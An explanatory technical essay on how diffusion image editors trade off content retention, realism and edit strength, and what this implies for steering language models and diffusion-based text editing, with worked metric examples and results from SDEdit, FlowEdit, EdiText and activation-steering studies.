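# What diffusion image editing teaches about changing a language model's behavior without losing content

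## What are image editors and people who steer language models trying to keep?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by removing random noise step by step. It can also edit existing pictures, for instance by turning a photograph into a painting or changing the color of a coat. A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and its developers and users often want to edit its behavior in a similar way, giving it a warmer tone, a more positive sentiment or a different persona while it still does its job. Both kinds of edit must keep part of the original. Image researchers have measured in some detail how much survives under which settings, but it is an open question how much of what they learned holds for language models.

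A dog's owner might want a photo of the dog on a beach turned into a painting. The painting should show the same dog in the same pose on the same beach, but it can leave out the individual grains of sand. Similarly, a company might want to make a customer-service reply sound warmer, such as "We will refund 84 dollars to your card by March 14". The wording can change completely, as long as the company still promises a refund of 84 dollars by March 14.

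Both cases fit the definition of image editing in *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shuai, Ding and colleagues, 2024): the result retains the desired contents of the source and reflects the target of the edit. The survey stresses that the retained contents can be higher-level than pixels, such as an animal's identity. For text, the contents to retain are nearly always higher-level.

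### How a diffusion model works

To a computer, the dog photo is a long list of numbers, $x_0$. During training, a program picks a random step $t$, draws random noise $z$ and mixes the two:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t z$$

*Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, in which the squares of $a_t$ and $b_t$ add up to 1. As $t$ rises, $a_t$ shrinks toward 0 and $b_t$ grows toward 1, so the picture of the dog goes from slightly grainy to pure static. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ and guesses the noise. Training minimizes the squared difference between the guess and the true $z$. After training on millions of pictures, the network can estimate the noise at any step.

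To generate a picture, the software starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise, the software removes a little of it, and these steps repeat at lower and lower noise levels until a clean picture remains. The network can also take a text prompt as input. A number called the guidance scale multiplies the difference between the network's noise estimates with and without the prompt.

Editing needs a starting point that still contains something of the original. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced the simplest method, noise-and-denoise editing. It adds noise to the original up to a chosen level $t_0$, between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing of the original left), and then has the model remove the noise. Another method, inversion, recovers the noise from which the model would have produced the original.

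### How a language model writes, and what steering adds

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "We will refund 84", the token "dollars" gets a high probability and "bananas" a very low one. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

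The model turns the text into probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds one vector for each token, called the activation, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. Each layer computes an update from the activations and adds it to them, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities.

Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves the trained network as it is. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* describes a very cheap recipe. Run the model on the word "Love" and record the activations at one layer, do the same for "Hate", and subtract. The difference is a steering vector, $v$. Then, while the model writes, replace the activation $h$ at that layer with

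$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A common variant, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested among others, takes the average activation over many texts that show the behavior and subtracts the average over texts that don't. For the customer reply, that would mean warm replies minus neutral ones.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the love-minus-hate vector, it continued with a declaration of love. The tone is warmer, but the continuation no longer gives a reason for hating anyone, which the sentence needed. The formula for $h'$ doesn't distinguish the tone of a reply from its refund amount, so whether the amount stays the same depends on how the later layers respond to the changed vector.

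### Three quantities

Three things are worth measuring when editing an image or steering a language model. Content retention is how much of the original survives. Realism (for images) or fluency (for text) is how closely the result resembles ordinary data. Edit strength is how strongly the result shows the wanted change.

Content retention, realism and edit strength don't guarantee one another. Meng and colleagues, who call content retention "faithfulness", point out that a random realistic photo is not faithful to the input at all, while the unedited input is perfectly faithful but may be quite unrealistic. They could describe their main experiment with those two quantities alone because they were turning crude colored strokes into images that looked like photographs, so realism was also the measure of edit strength. Turning the dog photo into a painting requires a separate measure of edit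 strength, because an editor that returns the photo untouched scores perfectly on retention and realism without producing a painting.

People who work on text arrived at the same three quantities separately. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) calls them style transfer intensity, content preservation and naturalness, and describes how a model can fail on one while doing well on the others. A model can turn a negative review positive but change the place names in it. It can keep the content but repeat the word "the" over and over. Or it can copy the input almost word for word, which keeps the content and reads naturally but transfers little or no style.

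A plot of two quantities hides such failures, and the best current image editors are an example. *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on instruction following, visual quality and visual consistency, which correspond respectively to edit strength, realism and content retention. (*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) uses much the same division.) The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, calculated from pairwise comparisons.

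| Editor | Instruction following | Visual quality | Visual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 (highest) | 1,149 (highest) | 846 (second lowest) |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 | 1,066 | 1,108 |
| GLM-Image | 787 (lowest) | 1,023 | 1,109 (highest) |

GPT Image 1.5 clearly wins on the first two columns, and it also ranked first on a separate leaderboard of human votes. But the consistency column shows that it tends to change things nobody asked it to change. GLM-Image has the opposite fault, which Jiang and colleagues call an "under-editing" trap, because it preserves the original well only by barely managing to edit it. The consistency scores come from a judge model that Jiang and colleagues trained themselves. It agreed with human experts on about 82% of pairs, so small gaps in that column mean little, but a gap of 260 points is large enough to matter.

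Steering can also make text worse in ways that tests of tone and factual recall don't measure. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the model continued 21% of positive film reviews in a negative tone without steering and 40% with it. Factual recall, tested separately, hardly declined. But perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from 17 to 29, so the steered text was much less fluent.

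Wu and colleagues guard against this by scoring all three quantities. A language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 for how well it shows the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

with 0 if any of the three is 0. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 0 therefore gets 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

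Even so, the score for $I$ measures only whether the response relates to the instruction. A warm, fluent reply that promises the customer 48 dollars could get full marks on all three. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, safety and truthfulness, among others, and the ranking of methods changed. Some steering methods beat plain prompting on the AxBench score, but when the wider side effects were counted, no steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. Retaining a language model's content therefore has to include keeping its answers correct.

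### The measures and their blind spots

For images, Meng and colleagues measured content retention by squared pixel distance: subtract the two pictures number by number, square the differences and add them up. For realism they used the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, which *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced. An image classifier named Inception turns each picture into a vector of $d$ numbers, and KID compares the vectors $x$ of the generated pictures with the vectors $y$ of real ones:

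$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(x,y) = \left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x^\top y + 1\right)^3$$

KID is close to 0 when generated pictures resemble real ones as much as the pictures within each group resemble each other. It describes a whole set of pictures, so it doesn't show whether any one of them still has the right dog. It also depends on which real pictures are used. If they are all photographs, a good painting of the dog would count as unrealistic.

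Text has rough counterparts. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. BLEU measures what share of the output's runs of one, two, three and four tokens also occur in a reference text, and combines the four shares into a score from 0 to 100. SacreBLEU is a standard implementation with a fixed way of splitting text into tokens. In style transfer, a correct rewrite is rarely available, so researchers often compare the output with the source text, as *Text Style Transfer* (2024) explains. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaces exact matches with a comparison of embeddings, vectors in which tokens with similar uses lie close together. Task accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

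Pixel distance and BLEU both penalize the change an editor wants. Turning a photo into a painting has to change the pixels, and making a reply warmer has to change its words. Researchers in both fields have dealt with this in much the same way, by hiding what should change before measuring what should stay. Mir and colleagues replaced style words with a placeholder before asking people to compare the content of two texts. Agreement between the raters rose from 0.17 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is still low. For edits that change an object's color, Jiang and colleagues compared only the object's lightness before and after, and required everything outside the object to match closely.

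### What the word "not" does to a similarity score

The worse defect is that a small change in wording can be a total change in content. Here are three rewrites of the refund reply, with the scores that SacreBLEU's formula and default tokenization give them against the original:

| Rewrite | Token edits | SacreBLEU | Content right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will not refund 84 dollars to your card by March 14. | 1 | 79 | No |
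| We will refund 48 dollars to your card by March 14. | 1 | 73 | No |
| Good news: your 84 dollars will be back on your card by March 14! | 9 | 27 | Yes |

Both measures rank the three replies in the wrong order, with the only one the company could send in last place. The refusal shares 12 of its 13 tokens with the original, and most of its longer runs of tokens, so it scores high on preservation.

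Embeddings mostly don't fix this, even though they are supposed to capture meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a copy that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 to a copy that negated it. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested three embedding models and found similarities between 0.80 and 0.96 for "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour". BERTScore compares embeddings, so it has the same problem. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) adds that scores of this type can reward generic text that has little to do with the reference.

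Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safeguard that relied on such a score in a working system. The software compared a rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 rewrites Frias gave it that broke the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changed quantities were among the errors it handled worst, so a check like this could miss a changed refund amount.

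Embeddings do seem to contain some trace of negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models distinguished them fairly well, though on small test sets. But in ordinary writing a reversal changes one word and a faithful paraphrase changes many, so wording affects the embeddings much more than meaning does.

Training a measure on negated sentences makes it more sensitive to negation but, it seems, to little else. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) trained BLEURT, another learned text measure, this way in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. On a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, their version had a sensitivity to negation of 0.93, compared with 0.15 for the widely used BLEURT-20. Its sensitivity to replaced numbers was 0.09, compared with 0.05 for BLEURT-20.

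So a high similarity score is weak evidence that edited text kept its content. Checking the promise, the amount and the date directly is a more sensible test for the refund reply. Task accuracy is a similarly direct check for a steered model, but it covers only the tasks included in the test.

### Three grades of transfer

A finding about images can bear on language models in three ways, which differ a good deal in how much they justify.

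Sometimes the same mathematics applies to images and text. Diffusion language models, which write by removing noise or masks from a whole text, are diffusion models too. The guidance formula combines two predictions, and the algebra is the same whether they are about pixels or tokens. The derivation therefore carries over, but the numerical settings may not, since a setting that works for pictures of bedrooms may not work for emails.

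In some cases, researchers have tested the method on language models, whether or not the equations match. These tests are direct evidence, but only for the models and tasks tested. Wu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used small models from 2024, the Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters.

Noise level in image editing is only analogous to steering strength in language models. A user can set either one too high, but noise is random and a network trained to remove it runs afterwards, whereas a steering vector pushes in the same direction every time, and plain steering has no later step meant to bring the activations back to normal. Whether the two settings produce similar curves has to be established by experiment.

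## How does the noise level decide what survives in an image?

Noise-and-denoise editing has one main setting, the noise level $t_0$. A crude sketch still looks crude if $t_0$ is too low, and becomes a convincing photograph of something else if it is too high. Meng and colleagues measured the results between these extremes, and researchers still compare newer editors with their method, SDEdit.

SDEdit starts from an input picture called the guide, which can be a photo with a few brushstrokes on it or just a rough painting, such as a grey block under a blue strip for a church under the sky. It adds random noise to the guide once, up to level $t_0$, then runs the usual generation process from there instead of from pure noise. Each step removes some noise and then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. For stroke paintings, Meng and colleagues used 500 steps.

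In this basic version, the process doesn't use the guide again after adding noise to it. Whatever still shows through the noise can shape the result, and the network fills in the rest from its training. The noise hides the hard edges of the brushstrokes, but the grey block remains as a vague patch, which a network trained on photographs of churches turns into a church. A second run gives a different church because the noise is random.

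### The trade-off curve

To measure the effect of $t_0$, Meng and colleagues took photographs of churches from LSUN, a large collection of scene pictures, and turned each into a fake stroke painting by blurring it and reducing it to six colors. They ran SDEdit on the same paintings at eleven noise levels, from 0.01 to 1. As $t_0$ rose, KID fell, so the results looked more like real photographs, but their squared pixel distance from the painting grew. They found that values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides.

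SDEdit suggests using a binary search to choose a noise level within that range. The software makes one picture and asks the user whether it should be more realistic or more faithful to the guide. The answer rules out the levels on one side, and the software next tries the middle of the remaining range. For a large batch, SDEdit runs the search on one randomly chosen picture and uses the resulting level for all the others.

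The right noise level depends on the guide. An all-white picture is so far from any photograph that only a large $t_0$ can produce a realistic result, and very little of the guide then survives. The guide also matters in less extreme cases. When Meng and colleagues varied the number of colors in the church paintings, three-color paintings led to less realistic images than fifty-color ones (KID of 0.023 versus 0.013), although the distance from the guide was about the same (36.0 versus 37.4).

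Pixel distance misses some losses that a person would notice at once. In another test, Meng and colleagues made stroke paintings of 6,000 faces, ran SDEdit on them and checked the results with face-recognition software. Gender was correct for 81% of the faces and glasses for 92%. Some of the errors may come from the paintings, since glasses can easily disappear when a face is painted in six flat colors.

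The trade-off also depends on the method and model. On the church paintings, SDEdit had a KID of 0.016 and a distance of 38. e4e, an older method based on a different kind of image generator, had a KID of 0.035 and a distance of 69. So a better method can improve both realism and content retention, even though raising $t_0$ within SDEdit improves realism at the expense of content.

### What Proposition 1 proves

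Meng and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on how far SDEdit can move a picture. Their Proposition 1 applies to a version of diffusion that adds noise without shrinking the original, so $a_t = 1$. If $\|s_\theta(x,t)\|^2 \le C$ for every picture and noise level, then with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\|x_g - \hat{x}\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2\left(C\sigma^2 + d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta\right)$$

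Here $x_g$ is the guide, $\hat{x}$ is the result, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise at level $t_0$. $d$ is the number of values in the picture, 196,608 for a color picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The score, $s_\theta$, is the network's estimate of the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. $C$ is an upper limit on the score's squared length, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails.

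The term with $C$ limits how far the network's steps can change the picture. The other terms limit the random noise that the software adds along the way. For a picture of this size and $\delta = 0.01$, the two terms with $\delta$ add only about 1% to $d$, so the bound is close to $\sigma^2 d + C\sigma^4$, which grows quickly with the noise level.

The proof has a gap, because it measures the distance from the guide after the noise has gone in, while the proposition is about the clean guide. It also adds squared lengths in a way that isn't generally valid. Both problems have a simple repair, which is to add up the lengths themselves and include the initial noise. With probability at least $1-2\delta$:

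$$\|x_g - \hat{x}\| \;\le\; \sqrt{C}\,\sigma^2 + 2\sigma\sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta}$$

*PIXELS* (Das Biswas, Shreve and colleagues, 2025) applies the original argument to a newer editor and states it in terms of distance from the noised version. The conclusion is much the same, that the image moves only a little when little noise is added.

However, the bound is quite loose. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so the squared distance between two pictures is at most $d$. In the schedule that Meng and colleagues list for churches, $\sigma$ is about 0.24 at $t_0 = 0.3$ and 1.95 at $t_0 = 0.5$. From about $t_0 = 0.44$ upward, the original bound exceeds $d$, so every possible picture satisfies it. They used $t_0 = 0.45$ for stroke edits with this kind of diffusion.

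The proposition also doesn't prove that the result is realistic at any noise level. It can only rule out realism, when the nearest realistic picture is further from the guide than the bound allows, as it may be for an all-white guide at low noise. A bound large enough to include a realistic picture doesn't guarantee that the result will be one.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), which covers a related use of noising and denoising, gives a reason why more noise can make the output more realistic. As the noise grows, the noisy versions of an unrealistic picture and a real one become more alike. The network then receives an input close to its training data, so its output is likely to resemble real data. But too much noise also removes the picture's meaning.

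### Why 0.5 means different things in different papers

Many papers give the noise level as a number from 0 to 1, but they don't all mix in the noise at the same rate. *UltraEdit* (2026), a recent image editor, uses the straight-line mix common in newer models:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,z$$

A signal-to-noise ratio makes different mixes comparable. It is the variance of the picture's part of the mix divided by the variance of the noise's part. If $x_0$ and $z$ both have variance 1, the ratio for the straight-line mix is

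$$\text{SNR} = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2$$

At $t = 0.3$ this is $(0.7/0.3)^2$, or about 5.4. At 0.5 it is exactly 1, and at 0.7 it is about 0.18.

For the LSUN experiments, Meng and colleagues used the older standard mix ($a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$), known as variance-preserving. Their schedule gives $a_t^2 = \exp(-0.1t - 9.95t^2)$, and the ratio is $a_t^2/(1-a_t^2)$. The noise takes over much sooner:

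| Stated noise level | SNR, straight-line mix | SNR, variance-preserving mix | Straight-line level with the same SNR as the variance-preserving mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.027 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.0072 | 0.92 |

The useful range of 0.3 to 0.6 for SDEdit on LSUN therefore corresponds to roughly 0.55 to 0.86 on the straight-line mix. Copying a setting of 0.5 from one kind of model to the other would make the noise about twelve times too high or too low relative to the picture.

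The conversion should match the ratio of $a_t$ to $b_t$ because the overall scale of the mix carries no information. Dividing $x_t$ by $a_t$ leaves $x_0 + (b_t/a_t)z$, so two mixes with the same ratio reveal equally much about the original. In practice the conversion is still only approximate, because pixel values don't usually have variance 1 and many current models add the noise to a compressed version of the picture.

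Large, even areas of an image remain recoverable under heavy noise because their neighboring pixels tend to be similar. At an SNR of 0.086, the noise has almost twelve times the variance of the picture. Averaging over a patch of 100 pixels of the same color reduces the noise variance by a factor of 100, which raises the ratio for the patch to 8.6. Fine texture, such as a single grain of sand, has no such neighbors to average with, so it disappears at much lower noise levels.

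### When the dog stops being a dog

This suggests that noise removes the sand first, then the fur, and the general shape of the dog last. An influential 2020 paper on diffusion models by Ho, Jain and Abbeel gave a similar description, reporting that at high noise "only large scale features are preserved". Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) disagree in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*.

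The researchers took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, ten from each of its 1,000 classes, which include dog breeds and pieces of furniture. They added noise up to a chosen step out of 1,000, then used a diffusion model to remove it without a class label or text prompt. To see what had changed, they fed the original and the result into an image classifier and compared its activations layer by layer. Early layers respond to small features such as edges and textures, and the last layer gives the class.

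At low noise, small features changed but the class stayed the same. Around the halfway step, the similarity between the original and edited images dropped sharply at the classifier's last layer, because most results now belonged to a different class. Similarity at the early layers changed much more smoothly, and after the drop those layers matched the original best. Other classifiers showed the same pattern. In the images themselves, one dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights.

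Denoising can produce a perfectly realistic result of the wrong kind. *NADD* (2026) illustrates this with data that cluster around 1 and −1, where a point that starts at 1 can come back at −1. Suppose that every point is exactly 1 or −1, with equal probability, and that the denoiser is ideal. Every result is then as realistic as the original, but it may have the wrong value. On the straight-line mix, the chance of this is about 1.5% at a noise level of 0.3, 22% at 0.5 and 42% at 0.7, compared with 50% for pure chance.

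In that example the risk rises gradually. Sclocchi and colleagues explain the abrupt change in images with a model in which small features make up larger ones. A class symbol, such as "leopard", expands into $s$ symbols for parts, such as a head and paws. Each of those expands into $s$ smaller parts, and so on for several levels. Each level has $v$ symbols, each with $m$ alternative expansions. Only a fraction $f = m/v^{s-1}$ of the possible combinations of $s$ symbols occurs.

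Because most combinations never occur, an ideal denoiser can often repair a damaged symbol from its neighbors, much as a reader corrects a misprint from the rest of the word. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the correct symbol at one level. All $s$ parts of a larger symbol are then right with probability $p^s$, so the odds against this are $R = p^{-s} - 1$. Let $r = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ be the chance that a different permitted combination belongs to the same larger symbol. Averaged over the possible rules, the probability one level up is approximately

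$$p' = \frac{1 + f r R}{1 + f R}$$

In one experiment, $v$ was 32, $m$ was 8, $s$ was 2 and there were ten levels, which gives the formula a tipping point at about $p = 0.29$. If $p$ is 0.35 at the bottom level, applying the formula ten times raises it to 0.97 for the class. If $p$ starts at 0.25, it falls to 0.03, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. A small difference in damage at the bottom therefore decides whether the class survives. The small symbols have no such tipping point, and some of them survive on their own and become parts of something else.

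This sharp transition requires $sf < 1$, so that repairs outpace errors at successive levels up the hierarchy. If more combinations are allowed, even slight damage spreads upward, and the denoiser cannot recover the class of a deep hierarchy. The formula is an approximation, but it agrees closely with exact calculations on the same artificial data. It is harder to establish that photographs have this structure, since the evidence is mainly that the curves look alike.

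Noise therefore removes detail, but it can also change what a picture shows. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes denoising as working from coarse to fine at the level of pixels, but distinguishes this from the levels of meaning in a picture. A large brown shape can survive but no longer be a dog, and an ear can keep its shape on a different animal. An edited image may therefore keep familiar details but lose what the user cared about.

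The exact position of the transition depends on how one measures it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* compared pictures using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and found the transition at 0.6 to 0.7 of the full process, based on 344 starting images with 128 runs each. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues found that changes come in connected chunks, which grow very large near the transition, and that text shows a similar effect.

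If the ImageNet model used the same variance-preserving schedule as above, which is standard for its type, the halfway step has an SNR of about 0.09, within the range Meng and colleagues recommend. Their trade-off curve couldn't have revealed the problem, because a model trained only on churches has no other class to turn a church into. In a general model, a text prompt that says "dog" would presumably make a change of species less likely, but it wouldn't ensure that the result is the same dog.

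### Choosing a level for each image

Meng and colleagues found that one shared noise level worked well for all reasonable guides in a task. More recent experiments suggest that a shared level works less well when the inputs differ a lot. Das Biswas and colleagues pasted parts of various pictures into one source picture and raised the noise from 0 until the result reached a fixed realism score. The more the two pictures differed, the more noise was needed. The hardest case combined a summer scene with a winter one. At a constant noise level of 0.2, the result looked unrealistic, and at the level needed to fix this, the model turned a snowy bank into a cloudy sky. This is one set of examples, but it fits what happened with the all-white guide.

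In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose the noise level for each picture automatically. They want to remove tiny changes that an attacker has made to fool a classifier. The usual method adds noise up to step 100 to every picture and then denoises it. After this treatment, the classifier labeled one picture of a dog "frog", but when the noise went only up to step 60, it labeled the picture "dog". The two cleaned pictures looked almost the same.

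The method measures the length of the score, $\|s_\theta(x)\|$, which tends to be smaller for ordinary pictures than for altered ones. A formula then adds more noise to pictures with longer scores. In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, this improved accuracy on both normal and attacked pictures.

The formula probably wouldn't work as well for editing. A clean photo of a dog has a small score, so the formula would give it little noise, even if the user wanted to turn it into a painting. The right amount of noise depends on the intended change as well as the picture. *Rethinking One-Step Image Editing through ChordEdit* (2026) suggests relatively high noise for changing an object's color, since the change must be consistent over a large area, and lower noise for changing a logo or text. But it leaves choosing the level from the prompt to future work, and its own settings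 are hand-tuned.

The best level can also change during a single edit. *HDR Reconstruction Boosting with Training-Free and Exposure-Consistent Diffusion* (2026) fills in the overexposed parts of photographs in four passes. With the level fixed at 0.6, each pass barely changed the picture. At 1.0, each pass discarded the previous result and the pictures became implausible. Starting high and lowering the noise with each pass added detail without losing consistency.

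### The noise level in flow-matching editors

Many current image generators are flow-matching models, which use the straight-line mix. The network predicts a velocity, the direction from the clean picture to the noise. The software removes the noise by taking small steps in the opposite direction. SDEdit works on these models unchanged.

*FlowEdit* (Kulikov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2024) edits the clean picture directly and adds noise only to copies. At each step, it adds the same noise to a copy of the original and a copy of the picture as edited so far. The network predicts a velocity for each copy, using a description of the original for the first and the target prompt for the second. The software subtracts the first velocity from the second and moves the clean picture by the difference. Most of the noise cancels out in the subtraction, leaving the change that the target prompt calls for.

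The user still controls the strength of the edit by choosing how noisy the copies are at the start, and full noise gives the strongest edit. Kulikov and colleagues compared their method with SDEdit on more than 250 image-prompt pairs, using Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They measured how well the results matched the prompts with CLIP similarity, and how much the structure changed with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look.

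| Model | Editor and strength | Match with prompt (higher is better) | Change in structure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | SDEdit, 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.251 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | SDEdit, 0.4 | 0.340 | 0.316 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | FlowEdit | 0.344 | 0.181 |
| FLUX | SDEdit, 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| FLUX | SDEdit, 0.75 | 0.331 | 0.348 |
| FLUX | FlowEdit | 0.337 | 0.223 |

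On both models, more noise made SDEdit follow the prompt better and changed the structure more, so the old trade-off still holds. FlowEdit did better on both measures. A strength of 0.2 on one model changed the structure about as much as 0.5 on the other, which again shows how poorly a setting transfers. "Strength" here is the share of the sampling steps that the software runs, which equals the noise level $t$ only if the steps are evenly spaced. The two models also ran with different guidance scales.

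FlowEdit has its own way of going wrong. *SNR-Edit* (2026) points out that a straight-line mix of the original with random noise only approximates the path the model itself would take. The network may then receive inputs unlike those it learned from, and the result can be a distorted background. (The "SNR" in the title stands for a method of correcting the noise and has nothing to do with the signal-to-noise ratio.)

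FlowEdit can also preserve too much. Kulikov and colleagues found that it often fails to change a pose or a whole background. They also found that a higher starting noise level may not be enough to change an image's style, which depends on fine texture. For style edits, they therefore had the model use only the target prompt during the last, least noisy steps. This made a bear in a river look more like a cartoon, but the image also differed more from the original photograph.

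## Does the noise level work as a control on text?

Noise-and-denoise editing suits pictures because a pixel can be slightly off without spoiling the picture. Words have no such in-between values, since nothing lies halfway between "refund" and "refuse". Researchers instead add noise to vectors that represent the text, or hide some of its tokens. Cutting off the end of a text also counts as noise mathematically, so the theory covers ordinary language models too. The noise level controls how much of a text survives, but tone often changes little over a wide range of noise levels, and then almost everything changes at once.

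### SDEdit applied to text

*EdiText* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies SDEdit to text with few changes. An encoder compresses a text into 32 vectors of 64 numbers each, a diffusion model works on these vectors, and a decoder turns them back into text. The diffusion model was trained on texts that were each labeled, for example as toxic or nontoxic. To edit a text, the software encodes it, adds noise up to a chosen step out of 250, and removes the noise with the label set to the desired attribute.

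In the main test, the system had to make 1,000 toxic answers harmless. OpenAI's moderation classifier rated the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1, and SacreBLEU measured their overlap with the originals.

| Noise added up to step | SacreBLEU against the original | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 0.81 |
| 125 | 72.9 | 0.81 |
| 150 | 58.8 | 0.79 |
| 175 | 34.7 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 0.11 |
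| 225 | 0.9 | 0.003 |

At step 150 the texts have lost 41 points of SacreBLEU but almost none of their toxicity. Toxicity drops sharply between steps 175 and 200, and by then hardly any of the original wording is left. The same thing happens in the opposite task, making harmless answers toxic. Toxicity is only 0.10 at step 175 and jumps to 0.55 at step 200, while SacreBLEU falls from 37 to 10.

A low SacreBLEU score doesn't prove that content is gone, since the warm version of the refund reply kept its content and scored 27. Some toxic answers may also contain only an insult, so a harmless version has to be a new text. But the sample edits that Lee and colleagues print suggest that real content disappears too. One harmless original calls something a valid concern, advises considering all the available information, and thanks the other person for raising it. Editing it to be toxic with noise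 up to step 125 changed only one word, "that" to "it". At step 200 the sentences kept their structure, but the valid concern became "a terrible idea", which reversed the speaker's opinion. At step 225 the output was a rant about a book and a Barbie doll.

Lee and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to the noise level, with small adjustments causing disproportionate changes. They also trained a version that sees the question each answer responds to, and it was similarly sensitive. Going from step 175 to step 200 lowered toxicity from 0.41 to 0.03 and SacreBLEU from 28 to 5.

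For finer control, they used an input that the network already had. At each step, the network receives its own previous guess at the finished text, a technique called self-conditioning. They started denoising from pure noise, but had the software supply the clean original in place of that guess until a chosen step, after which the network uses its own guesses. Supplying the original down to step 25 gave a SacreBLEU of 14.9 and a toxicity of 0.12. Stopping earlier, at step 175, gave 4.2 and 0.02.

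The range is narrow, but the trade-off is better. Adding noise up to step 200 leaves about the same toxicity as the first of those settings but gives only half the SacreBLEU score. Lee and colleagues also combined the two methods by starting from a noisy original and supplying the clean one as well. This filled the gap between steps 175 and 200 and beat the noise level alone on their plot of toxicity against the number of changed tokens.

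### Which editor wins depends on the measure

Lee and colleagues compared EdiText with two other editors. ParaGuide is also a diffusion model for text, and it uses a classifier to push its output toward the target with adjustable strength. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct is an ordinary language model that was instructed to edit the text. It has half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

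| Editor and setting | Hamming distance (lower is closer) | SacreBLEU (higher is closer) | BERTScore (higher is closer) | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdiText, noise up to step 175 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 0.923 | 0.58 |
| EdiText, noise up to step 200 | 28.9 | 7.6 | 0.865 | 0.11 |
| EdiText, clean original down to step 25 | 24.7 | 14.9 | 0.881 | 0.12 |
| ParaGuide, strength 200 | 25.3 | 14.9 | 0.903 | 0.45 |
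| ParaGuide, strength 10,000 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 0.889 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 27.2 | 31.1 | 0.903 | 0.35 |

EdiText is clearly ahead of Qwen on Hamming distance. Given the clean original as an input, it changes fewer tokens and leaves a third as much toxicity. Qwen is ahead on SacreBLEU, where its score is close to that of EdiText at step 175 but its output is much less toxic. Qwen is also slightly ahead on BERTScore.

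The likely reason is that Hamming distance compares two texts position by position. Putting "Hello!" in front of the refund reply shifts every token, so every position counts as changed even though the whole reply is still there. SacreBLEU counts matching runs of tokens anywhere in the text, so an insertion lowers the score much less. A model that writes its answer freely will often add or drop a word near the beginning, which greatly increases the Hamming distance. I don't think either measure settles which editor preserves meaning better.

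Prompting Qwen to make text toxic had almost no effect. Its output scored 0.002, and 0.000 when the prompt asked for the edit "as much as possible", compared with 0.55 and 0.85 for EdiText at its two highest noise levels. This is probably because Qwen was trained to be a polite assistant. It also made 77% of informal emails formal but only 19% of formal ones informal. A prompted model can therefore do poorly because its training discourages the edit, rather than because prompting is a poor way to control edits.

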